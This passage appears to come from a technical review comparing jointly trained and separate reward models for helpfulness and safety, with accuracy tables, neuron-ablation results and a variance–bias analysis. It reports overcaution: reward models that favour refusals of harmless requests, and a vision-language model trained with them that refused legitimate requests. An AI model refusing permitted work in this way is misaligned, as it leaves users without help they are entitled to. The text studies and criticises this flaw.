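Models trained on both kinds of data did well on both test sets, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models. Bai and colleagues found that when a little of the other kind of data was added to training data of one kind, large models' average accuracy on the two test sets rose steeply and then stayed nearly flat as the mix became more even, while small models' accuracy rose gradually to a peak near an even mix.

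Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed-data model may first identify the kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at identifying it. Another of their experiments supports this, because red-team prompts were easier to detect from the internal features of larger language models. With the 52-billion-parameter model and only 10 examples of harmful prompts, the detector scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features therefore contain the information a reward model would need to switch standards, though the experiment doesn't show that reward models use it.

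The researchers also kept the data mix fixed and multiplied the harmlessness loss by a weight $\lambda$ of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Average accuracy was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a weight of about 2.2 would give the two kinds equal influence overall. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

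When Bai and colleagues mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with comparisons of summaries, large models did as well on each as models trained on that data alone. This suggests that the losses come from labels that favour opposite kinds of response, not from variety in the data itself.

Mixing the two kinds of data made the scores slightly underconfident. Models trained only on helpfulness data predicted people's preferences with about the right confidence, while models trained on the mixture gave score gaps that were a little too small for how often they were right. According to the earlier analysis, conflicting labels should shrink the gaps somewhat.

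### A comparison of 54 small models

Tanwar and Atanasova made a similar comparison with small open models and then examined the models' internals. They used three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family, and three sizes of the newer SmolLM2. From each of the six backbones, they trained a helpful-only model, a harmless-only model and a mixed model, each with three random seeds, for a total of 54 models. They trained the whole backbone with the Bradley–Terry loss.

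Their data came from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons. The mixed model trained on all 161,000 pairs, and each single-objective model trained on its own subset. The mixed model saw at least as much data on each objective, so a lack of examples can't explain its losses. By Anthropic's counts, though, nearly three quarters of the pairs concern helpfulness, and Tanwar and Atanasova didn't try other proportions or loss weights.

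The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs of the kind it was trained on. The last column compares the mixed model's accuracy with the average for the two single-objective models.

| Backbone | Helpful-only (%) | Harmless-only (%) | Mixed (%) | Mixed model's shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
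| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall shrinks from about six points to one as the models grow, which agrees with Anthropic's results. GPT-2 shows no such trend, but the mixed version of GPT-2 Large varied much more between seeds than any other model, so its average is less reliable.

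Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF made their small language models worse at standard tests and their large ones better, and they warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

Tanwar and Atanasova also tested the models on three public benchmarks. The clearest results come from XSTest, which here has 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six backbones.

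| Reward model | Should refuse (%) | Should respond (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 98.67 | 5.76 | 52.2 |
| Helpful-only | 11.51 | 91.36 | 51.4 |
| Mixed | 86.08 | 63.91 | 75.0 |

The harmless-only model scored the refusal higher on nearly every prompt, whether or not the request was dangerous, while the helpful-only model nearly always scored it lower. Each therefore got one half of the test mostly right and the other half mostly wrong, and neither could distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones very well. The mixed model ranked the refusal first for 86% of the dangerous prompts and 36% of the harmless ones. Its average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than either single-objective model's.

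Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training often makes a reward model worse than its single-objective counterparts. On XSTest, that is true only if we compare the mixed model with the harmless-only model on dangerous prompts and with the helpful-only model on harmless ones. Choosing between the two single-objective models in this way would average 95.0%, but a developer would first have to know which prompts were dangerous.

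Increasing model size greatly reduced only one of the mixed model's two kinds of error. From the smallest SmolLM2 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 98.1% on prompts that deserve a refusal, but only from 66.1% to 68.1% on prompts that deserve an answer.

On a RewardBench test with 100 dangerous requests, the mixed model ranked the refusal first for 41.6% of them, compared with 95.8% for the harmless-only model. Even the largest SmolLM2 model reached only 69.0% after mixed training, compared with 99.7% after harmless-only training. A language model trained with these mixed scores would often earn a higher reward for complying with a dangerous request. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the high share of helpfulness data, and Anthropic's results suggest that a higher weight on the harmlessness loss might recover part of it.

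Mixing the two kinds of data lowered scores on the safety benchmarks much more than on the helpfulness benchmarks. The mixed model averaged 50.3% on the 17 helpfulness tasks, compared with 51.3% for the helpful-only model. On the 8 harmlessness tasks, it averaged 60.6%, compared with 70.8% for the harmless-only model. Part of the harmless-only model's lead comes from the choice of tasks, since five of the eight reward only refusals.

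The averages on helpfulness are low because the helpful-only model did very badly on some tasks. LLMBar, for example, has four adversarial tests in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The helpful-only model scored between 21% and 41% on these tests, and the harmless-only model between 64% and 74%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to responses that are only superficially helpful. But the harmless-only model scored just 17.8% on an easy set of AlpacaEval pairs, where a strong model wrote one response and a much weaker one wrote the other. It may simply give low scores to responses that look helpful, which would improve its accuracy only when those responses are actually worse.

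### Measuring what the mixed model retains

To summarise how much the mixed model loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define a measure called behavioural retention. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

The measure is the share of items the mixed model got right, out of all the items that at least one single-objective model got right. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova call these values low and take them as evidence of interference.

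However, two opposed models almost automatically meet the standard this measure sets. If one scorer reverses all of another's rankings, then for every pair without a tie, one of the two is right, even if the first scorer guesses at random. The helpful-only and harmless-only models are close to opposites on many of these tests. Their union picks whichever model is right on each item, which nobody could do without already having the labels.

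When the union covers nearly every item, retention is almost the same as the mixed model's ordinary accuracy:

| Task | Mixed model's accuracy (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| XSTest, should respond | 63.9 | 67.7 |
| LLMBar, one adversarial test | 21.4 | 23.8 |

The helpful-only model scored 23.5% on that LLMBar test, and the mixed model scored about two points lower. The 24% retention figure makes this gap look much larger than it is. The held-out HH-RLHF results are a better guide to how much mixing the data reduces accuracy.

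Even when the mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models. This finding doesn't depend on the measure above, and it is consistent with the underconfidence in Anthropic's mixed models.

### Neurons that both objectives use

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the source of the conflict in individual neurons. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given token. They averaged each neuron's activation in the helpful-only model over the helpfulness data and called the 10% with the highest averages helpfulness neurons. They selected harmlessness neurons in the same way from the harmless-only model.

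Overlap here is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was about 50%, which means that two lists of 100 neurons would share about 67. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer had an overlap of 30%, or about 46 shared neurons out of 100.

The overlap may exist simply because both models began as copies of the same pretrained network, not because helpfulness and harmlessness are linked. A high average activation may just identify neurons that respond strongly to most text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models inherit representations from the language models they start from. The random lists don't control for this. A better control would be a reward model trained on an unrelated objective, such as summary quality.

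In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) included controls of this kind, but for language models rather than reward models. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on preference data for several objectives, and ranked neurons by how much training changed their activations. The rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other, and much less with those for reasoning and information extraction. Inheritance alone therefore doesn't explain the overlap in these models. However, the training method could only rescale the activations of existing neurons, which may have made the two objectives more likely to rely on the same ones.

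Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons matter by setting groups of neurons in the mixed model to zero, a procedure called ablation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both lists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| On the harmlessness list only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| On the helpfulness list only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

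The shared neurons clearly matter to the mixed model's rankings. But the two lists of 100 neurons have 67 in common, which leaves only 33 unique to each list, so the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others. To show that a shared neuron matters more than an unshared one, the researchers would have to remove equal numbers of each.

They also removed the harmlessness neurons from the harmless-only model. Its accuracy on XSTest fell by 27.5 points from 98.7% for prompts it should refuse, and rose by 27.1 points from 5.8% for prompts it should answer. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret such opposite changes as a sign that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. However, any damage that made the rankings more random would have a similar effect, because it would move both accuracies towards 50%. The effect also varied widely between backbones. Removing these neurons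 lowered the average on harmlessness tasks by 24.5 points in the largest SmolLM2 model but made almost no difference in GPT-2 Large.

The last test, activation patching, comes closest to showing a conflict. The researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons into the mixed model, once from the helpful-only model and once from the harmless-only model, and recorded whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

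| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random neurons, as a control | +0.38 | +0.09 |

On the harmlessness tasks, the two patches usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, and none of the eight tasks had a positive average. The helpfulness tasks showed no clear pattern, with eight negative averages, seven positive and two zero. The score weights small and large changes equally.

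Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete for the same neurons and that this competition is a key reason the mixed model is less accurate. The patching results support a weaker claim. The harmless-only model ranks refusals first and the helpful-only model ranks answers first, so copying neurons that influence those rankings should push the mixed model in opposite directions even if sharing neurons doesn't cause the accuracy loss. To show that it does, the researchers would need to give each objective its own neurons and find that accuracy recovers.

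Chen and colleagues found a more consistent effect in language models. They copied the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one. The patched model became more helpful and less safe on all three backbones, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. They measured both qualities with scoring models from the Safe RLHF project, so Pandit and colleagues' doubts about its cost model may apply here too. As with the reward models, the experiment shows that the shared neurons can carry either behaviour, but it doesn't show that a network has too few neurons for both.

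### Which findings should carry over to separate heads

These experiments largely measure how well a scalar model identifies which standard applies to each pair. A two-head model doesn't have to do this, because its heads can rank the same pair differently. The single-objective models' low scores on each other's data therefore aren't evidence that a two-head model would have low accuracy.

The harmless-only model's 5.76% on harmless XSTest prompts reflects a different problem. Refusing a harmless request isn't safer than answering it, so a good safety score should be about the same for both responses. A safety head or a separate safety model trained only on red-team comparisons could easily have the same fault. Adding safety labels on harmless requests might help, but adding a second backbone wouldn't.

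The ratio of helpfulness to safety data should matter less with two heads, since it would only affect how much each objective shapes the shared features. Scores should also shrink less, because opposing labels would train different heads.

Because the overlap between neurons arises in the backbone, it is more likely to carry over to a model with several heads, but it may do less damage there. As the earlier linear example showed, two exactly opposite targets can share a feature if their heads use opposite signs. The two single-objective models are close to exact opposites. The accuracies of exact opposites would add up to 100, and theirs add up to 110 on the XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal, 97 on those that deserve an answer and 105 on the easy AlpacaEval pairs. A safety head could probably reuse much of what the backbone learned from helpfulness data by reversing its sign.

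The held-out results also limit how much a second backbone could have helped on this data. The largest SmolLM2 model lost about one point from having both a single output and a single set of weights. The shared weights can't have caused a much larger loss than that unless sharing also brought benefits that hid it. In the smallest model, either the single output or the shared weights could account for most of the six-point loss. Training a two-head model on the same backbone and data would separate the two effects.

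HH-RLHF has the separate labels that such an experiment needs, but some other datasets combine theirs before training. *Helpful or Safe?* examines a popular version of UltraFeedback that reduces four ratings to one preference label for each pair of responses, and argues that this forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. A second head trained on those labels would learn the same thing as the first.

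HH-RLHF can't be used to test how well two heads handle conflict pairs, because each of its comparisons has a label for either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both. That test needs a dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF, which has both labels for the same pairs.

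## When does training objectives together make a reward model more accurate?

Training objectives together helps most when one of them has little data and another, with more data, favours similar responses. The backbone can then learn features from the larger dataset that it couldn't have learned from the smaller one. In two recent papers, jointly trained reward models beat some alternatives by more than 10 points. But only one experiment in those papers compares joint training with separate models, and the theory in both papers assumes that one set of backbone weights suits every objective.

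### Adding comparisons to scarce ratings

Zhang and colleagues designed their reward model, SMORM, to make up for the shortage of good attribute ratings. Its preference head learns from comparisons, and its attribute heads learn from ratings. After training, a developer can use the preference score alone, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of those two. The researchers expected the comparisons to make the attribute heads more accurate. They also expected the ratings to make the preference head harder to exploit, because a language model would have to do well on several qualities at once.

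To test the first idea, they trained attribute-only models on ratings and joint models on ratings plus comparisons. The smaller dataset combined HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses with 40,000 comparisons, and the larger one combined UltraFeedback's 240,000 rated responses with 400,000 comparisons. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the attribute scores, first for the attribute-only model and then for the joint one. Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench with deliberately difficult chat pairs.

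| Backbone | Dataset | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Smaller | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 | 39.0 → 39.3 |
| Gemma 2B | Larger | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 | 50.0 → 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Smaller | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 | 60.1 → 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Larger | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 | 65.1 → 61.0 |

Joint training raised both overall scores in all four settings. The largest gains came with Mistral and the smaller dataset, where accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 54.3% to 83.6%, even though HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute. The Chat Hard score barely improved with the smaller dataset and fell with the larger one.

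Several of the attribute-only models did little better than chance, so they were easy to beat. Plain averaging may partly explain their low scores. HelpSteer2's attributes include complexity and verbosity, which a plain average counts as much as correctness. NVIDIA's team instead tuned the weight of each attribute. The joint Mistral model in the third row scored 79.9% with a plain average. A Mistral model with the same training data scored 89.0% when Zhang and colleagues added a small network to weight the attributes for each prompt. The attribute-only models in the table had no such network.

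The individual heads improved too. On RM-Bench pairs that match in style and differ only in content, an attribute-only model's correctness head gave the better response no advantage on average, while a joint model's gave it a lead of 0.43 on a normalised scale. Complexity scores should barely differ within these pairs, and the variance of the difference fell from 1.29 in the attribute-only model to 0.11 in the joint one. Training on the comparisons evidently made the attribute heads more sensitive to content.

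### Does the gain come from sharing or from extra data?

The joint models learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons that the attribute-only models lacked. A separate attribute model could also benefit from those comparisons if the developer trained its backbone on them first and then on the ratings. ArmoRM's developers worked in that order, though they froze the backbone before fitting the attribute heads. Without a separate model trained in that order as a baseline, the 13.9-point gain shows that comparisons help the attribute heads, but not that the preference and attribute heads need to share a backbone.

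Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they turned existing ratings into comparisons and trained Llama 3.2 3B on both forms of the data. The attribute score on RewardBench rose from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% with UltraFeedback. Adding a ranking loss therefore helped even without new judgements, but by much less than 13.9 points and from a baseline near chance. With HelpSteer2, accuracy on reasoning rose from 54.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 55.8% to 50.7%.

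The benefit also ran from the ratings to the preference head:

| Backbone | Comparisons | Preference-only, RewardBench (%) | Joint model's preference head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 |

The preference-only figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences in training may account for some of the gap. In the two settings with 40,000 comparisons, averaging three preference-only models, each trained from a different random seed, added about one point, which is less than the ratings added.

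The gain seems to have come more from the kind of label than from the amount of data. In another test, the researchers used Gemma and 400,000 comparisons, and added only HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated responses. Accuracy on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rose from 73.4% to 83.2%.

The gain may be smaller for a stronger backbone. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected comparisons of responses that already had ratings, to test training on ratings against training on comparisons with matched data. A 70-billion-parameter model that combined both kinds of training scored 94.1% on RewardBench, against 93.0% for one trained on helpfulness ratings alone.

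Joint training helped without a finely tuned balance between the losses. Zhang and colleagues gave the attribute loss a weight of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 relative to the preference loss. At 0.01 the attribute heads did slightly worse than an attribute-only model, and at 10 the preference head did slightly worse than a preference-only model. In all other cases, the heads did better than these baselines.

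Some additional objectives are less reliable. In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested GRM, which trains a reward model to keep predicting text as well as scoring it. Its RewardBench score ranged from about 45% to 65% depending on the loss weight, and was never higher than the ordinary preference model's. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), however, reports that training a scoring head and a language head on one backbone improved ranking in models that judge edited images, with 85.1% accuracy on one benchmark.

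### Joint heads compared with two separate models

The SMORM paper's most direct test of shared weights is a reinforcement learning experiment. Zhang and colleagues compared a joint model with the combined scores of a preference model and an attribute model, both built on Gemma 2B and trained separately. To keep extra data from affecting the result, they used only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the comparison dataset.

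They used the scores in two experiments. In one, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. In the other, they selected the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, which made the reward models more likely to give poor responses high scores. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on data from the same source as the prompts, then rated the results in place of people.

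The joint model did clearly better than the separate pair in both experiments. When choosing among many responses, the pair did even worse than an ordinary preference model. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, whose errors made the combined score worse. In the joint model, the attribute heads were more accurate, and the preference head did about as well alone as combined with them.

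This is good evidence that sharing can help when one scorer has too little data, but it doesn't show that two well-trained models would also do worse than a shared one. The result also depends on how the developer combines the scores, because giving the weak attribute model less weight, or leaving it out, would have limited the damage. The attributes didn't include safety, so the experiment didn't test a conflict between safety and another attribute.

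In a separate check, GPT-4o compared language models trained with different rewards on 500 prompts. With the smaller dataset, the model trained with SMORM's preference head won 75.7% of comparisons against the one trained with an ordinary preference model and lost 23.8%. The researchers also report that training with SMORM raised scores on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, while training with the ordinary preference model raised only complexity and verbosity. Those scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, so they are weaker evidence than GPT-4o's judgements.

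To explain why the preference head works so well alone, Zhang and colleagues prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. If $r_s$ is the preference score and $r_m$ the average of the attribute scores, then under their assumptions

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. A preference score of 4 then guarantees an attribute average of at least 1, and a preference score of 6 guarantees at least 2. The second response has a higher minimum, but its actual average could still be lower than the first one's. The guarantee also covers only the average. A response with four attributes at 3 and safety at 0 has a respectable average of 2.4.

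### Helpfulness and harmlessness in Pragma-VL

Pragma-VL's parallel reward model has separate heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and their weighted total. Wen and colleagues trained its backbone and all three heads together, then compared it with the single-output model described earlier and a sequential version. For the sequential version, they first trained the backbone and two heads on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. They then froze those weights and trained a small network to turn the two scores into a weighted total.

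The table gives accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 points.

| Version | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) | Weighted total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

Each version has one backbone, so none of these results come from separate models. The sequential and parallel versions were also both trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the parallel version's 4.7-point lead on harmlessness must come from something else, such as the additional loss on the weighted total.

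The training data may also have contributed. The parallel version's attribute heads learned from the ratings in both the 7,853 preference pairs and the 13,802 individually rated responses, while the sequential version's attribute heads learned only from the individually rated responses. On pairs that differed by at least 4 points, both versions were 98.2% accurate on harmlessness.

A simpler explanation for the gap on the weighted total is that the last network in the sequential version receives only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, while the parallel version's third head uses the backbone's features, which also reflect the prompt. The prompt matters because GPT-4o, which labelled the data, set the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness separately for each prompt. Suppose two refusals each score −1 for helpfulness and +1 for harmlessness. The total is −1 if the request was innocent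 and helpfulness has all the weight, but +1 if the request was dangerous and harmlessness has all the weight. The sequential version has to give both refusals the same total because their scores are the same.

Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same vision-language model. On the BeaverTails-V safety benchmark, they measured how often each trained model beat the original:

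| Reward model | Win rate, helpfulness (%) | Win rate, harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | 13.9 | 29.1 |
| Sequential | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Parallel | 62.7 | 67.9 |

The model trained with the single output gave standard refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. The reward model gave those refusals high scores, so a developer who looked only at the reward might have missed the problem.

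In a related setting, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained a network to predict an image's final rewards while a diffusion model was still generating the image. Here too, separate heads on one backbone led to better results on all three rewards than a single shared head.

The benefit of extra heads is much smaller when the backbone is frozen. For ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues compared five attribute heads with a single head trained to predict the average of the same five ratings. The five heads scored 0.17 points higher across four benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, and 1.08 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one.

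With ordinary linear regression, there would have been no difference at all. Every response has all five ratings, so the heads share one feature matrix $\Phi$, and by the earlier formula their average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top a_k = (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}a_k\right)$$

The right-hand side is the best single head for the average rating, so ProbeRM's small gains must come from the ways it differs from ordinary regression. It limits each score to between 1 and 5, uses a loss that is less sensitive to large errors, and tunes each head separately.

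*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also found little difference between two versions of a more elaborate reward head. The version trained on 19 attributes averaged 66.2 across five benchmarks, and the one trained only on preferences averaged 65.8.

### Why pooling data can reduce error

Zhang et al. and Wen et al. both explain their results with Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset determines a model's parameters. Information from independent datasets adds up. If two objectives depend on the same backbone weights, training on both gives more information about those weights than training on either one alone.

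More information means less variance, which is how much the estimated weights would change if we collected a new dataset of the same size. The expected squared error of a score has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{label noise}$$

Joint training lowers the variance and doesn't affect the label noise, so the total error must fall if the bias is zero. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a similar regularising benefit, in which learning features useful for several tasks helps prevent a network from overfitting.

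Suppose helpfulness and safety depend on one shared parameter. The helpfulness data carry 4 units of information about it, and the safety data carry 1. The variance of the estimate is the inverse of the information, so separate models have variances of 1/4 = 0.25 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A joint model has all 5 units, so its variance is 1/5 = 0.20. Both objectives gain, but safety gains far more because its own data carry less information.

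We would expect this pattern if SMORM's attribute heads benefited from a larger set of comparisons. The same argument applies to safety labels, which are often scarcer than general preference data.

### When the objectives need different weights

Now suppose the best parameter value for safety differs from the best value for helpfulness by $d$. The joint estimate is an average of the two separate estimates, weighted by their information:

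$$\hat\theta = \frac{4\hat\theta_h + \hat\theta_s}{5}$$

On average, it lies $d/5$ away from the best value for helpfulness and $4d/5$ away from the best value for safety. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives

$$E_h = 0.20 + 0.04\,d^2, \qquad E_s = 0.20 + 0.64\,d^2$$

Sharing helps helpfulness if $E_h$ is below 0.25, and it helps safety if $E_s$ is below 1. Both conditions reduce to $d^2 < 1.25$.

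| Difference between the best values | Helpfulness error, shared | Safety error, shared |
|---|---|---|
| $d=0$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $d=1$ | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| $d^2=1.25$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| $d=2$ | 0.36 | 2.76 |
| Separate models, any $d$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Sharing affects accuracy most for the objective with less data, improving it when $d$ is small and reducing it when $d$ is large. At $d=2$, sharing nearly triples the error on safety, because the helpfulness data largely determine the shared parameter.

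The limit of 1.25 is the sum of the two separate variances, 0.25 and 1. In general, sharing wins only if

$$d^2 < \frac{1}{I_h} + \frac{1}{I_s}$$

where $I_h$ and $I_s$ are the amounts of information in the two datasets. With ten times as much data for both objectives, the limit falls to 0.125. A developer with little data may therefore benefit from sharing, while one with plenty of data for the same objectives may do better with separate models.

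SMORM's results fit this prediction only partly. On both backbones, its preference head gained more with 40,000 comparisons than with 400,000. The attribute heads followed the same pattern on Mistral, but on Gemma their RewardBench gain was larger with the larger dataset. The two datasets differed in their sources of ratings as well as in size.

The strict inequalities in both papers depend on the assumption of zero bias, which in this example means $d=0$. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that a model with enough capacity and training is approximately unbiased. That is true if some setting of the backbone's weights suits every objective, but not in cases like the earlier one-feature example, where the backbone is too small to fit both targets.

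Zhang and colleagues also assume that overall preference and the attributes are positively correlated to argue that the gain is more than zero. But their proof squares the overlap between the objectives' gradients, so a negative overlap of the same size would add just as much information. A positive correlation doesn't rule out bias either, because two objectives can agree on most responses and still need somewhat different features.

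The difference $d$ is large when the objectives need different features and the backbone can't provide both. Disagreement between labels doesn't necessarily make $d$ large, because two heads can use the same backbone features with opposite signs.

The theorems also describe what happens as the amount of data becomes very large compared with the number of parameters, but these models have billions of weights and only thousands of training examples. The theorems show only that a low squared error limits how wrong the predicted preferences can be, not that a lower squared error guarantees a better ranking. Adding 10 to every correct score, for example, produces a squared error of 100 without changing the order of any pair.

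Wen and colleagues go further and claim that parallel training always has a lower error than sequential training. Their proof assumes that the second stage of sequential training changes the backbone and makes it worse for the first stage's objectives. In their experiment, however, they froze the backbone in the second stage, so the proof doesn't apply to the model they tested.

A developer can also share data without sharing weights. In the example with $d=2$, the most accurate estimate for helpfulness is a weighted average that puts about 5% on the safety estimate, and the most accurate one for safety puts about 19% on the helpfulness estimate. The errors are 0.24 and 0.81, lower than with either full sharing or no sharing. Two separate models can hold these two different values, which a single shared parameter can't do. Llama 2's reward models did roughly this, with separate weights and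 mixed training data.

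## Which design is more accurate when helpfulness and safety disagree?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that answers this question. Researchers would need to train a two-head model and two separate models on the same labels, then compare them on conflict pairs, where the more helpful response is the less safe one. The nearest experiments compare multi-head models with single-output models, and their results vary with the starting model and with how the developer combines the scores.

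### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose the helpfulness and safety labels favour the same response in 80% of test pairs. A safety head that had only learned to copy the helpfulness labels would score 80% on safety and get every conflict pair wrong. If $c$ is the share of conflict pairs, overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-c)\,A_{\text{agree}} + c\,A_{\text{conflict}}$$

so quite different safety heads can get almost the same result:

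| Safety head | Agreeing pairs (%) | Conflict pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the helpfulness labels | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Relies mostly on helpfulness | 95 | 25 | 81 |
| Has learned about safety | 82 | 77 | 81 |

Accuracy on conflict pairs should also take both scores into account. Exactly one score is right if the two rank the responses the same way, and either both are right or both are wrong if they rank them in opposite ways. A single-output model gives only one ranking, so its helpfulness and safety accuracies on conflict pairs add up to 100%, ignoring ties.

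The most useful figure is how often both heads, or both models, are right about the same conflict pair. It can't be calculated from their separate accuracies alone. If one scorer is right on 80% of conflict pairs and the other on 70%, both could be right on anywhere from 50% to 70% of them.

### Conflict pairs are different from refusal tests

The XSTest results for mixed-data models don't measure accuracy on pairs where helpfulness and safety disagree, because each XSTest pair has only one label. On a dangerous prompt, that label marks the refusal as better but doesn't record which response was more helpful.

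PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two don't always conflict on a dangerous prompt. In one of two examples from Ji and colleagues, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A suggests paying through an intermediary, while response B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators preferred B for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

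In the other example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both responses describe ways to break in, and both are labeled "severe harm". Annotators found A more helpful and B less harmful, so this is a conflict pair in which neither response refuses.

The annotation guidelines make conflicts between helpfulness and safety likely. Annotators judge helpfulness by accuracy first, then by how much relevant information a response gives and how well it follows instructions. They judge safety separately. Under these rules, complete and correct instructions for building a bomb rate as very helpful but unsafe. A refusal that gives a reason also counts as more helpful than a curt one.

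The safety label marks the safer of two responses, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and classified the response labelled safer as unsafe in 82.2% of them. A reward model could therefore rank these pairs well by comparing degrees of harm, but still be poor at recognising when a refusal is right.

Some conflicts also matter more than others. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) distinguishes informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In one informative case, a user wants help with a phishing site. A response that declines but offers legitimate guidance is much more helpful than a bare refusal and only slightly less harmless. An uninformative conflict might be between two bare refusals with slightly different scores. A test that counts both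 kinds equally gives a reward model as much credit for telling apart near-identical refusals as for recognising a dangerous answer.

### How often the labels conflict

Ji and colleagues don't report what share of their pairs conflict, but *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which tests a method for balancing the two objectives, gives a partial count. It kept only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs whose responses had different severity levels and whose more helpful response was not the safer one. That left 3,552 pairs from what it reports as about 90,000 prompts, or roughly 4%. The true share must be higher because this filter excludes conflicts between equally severe responses, such as the database example.

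The share of pairs with conflicting objectives varies a great deal between datasets. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, a sibling of PKU-SafeRLHF. In HelpSteer, attributes conflict in 11.86% of pairs when three attributes are considered and in 17.94% when all five are.

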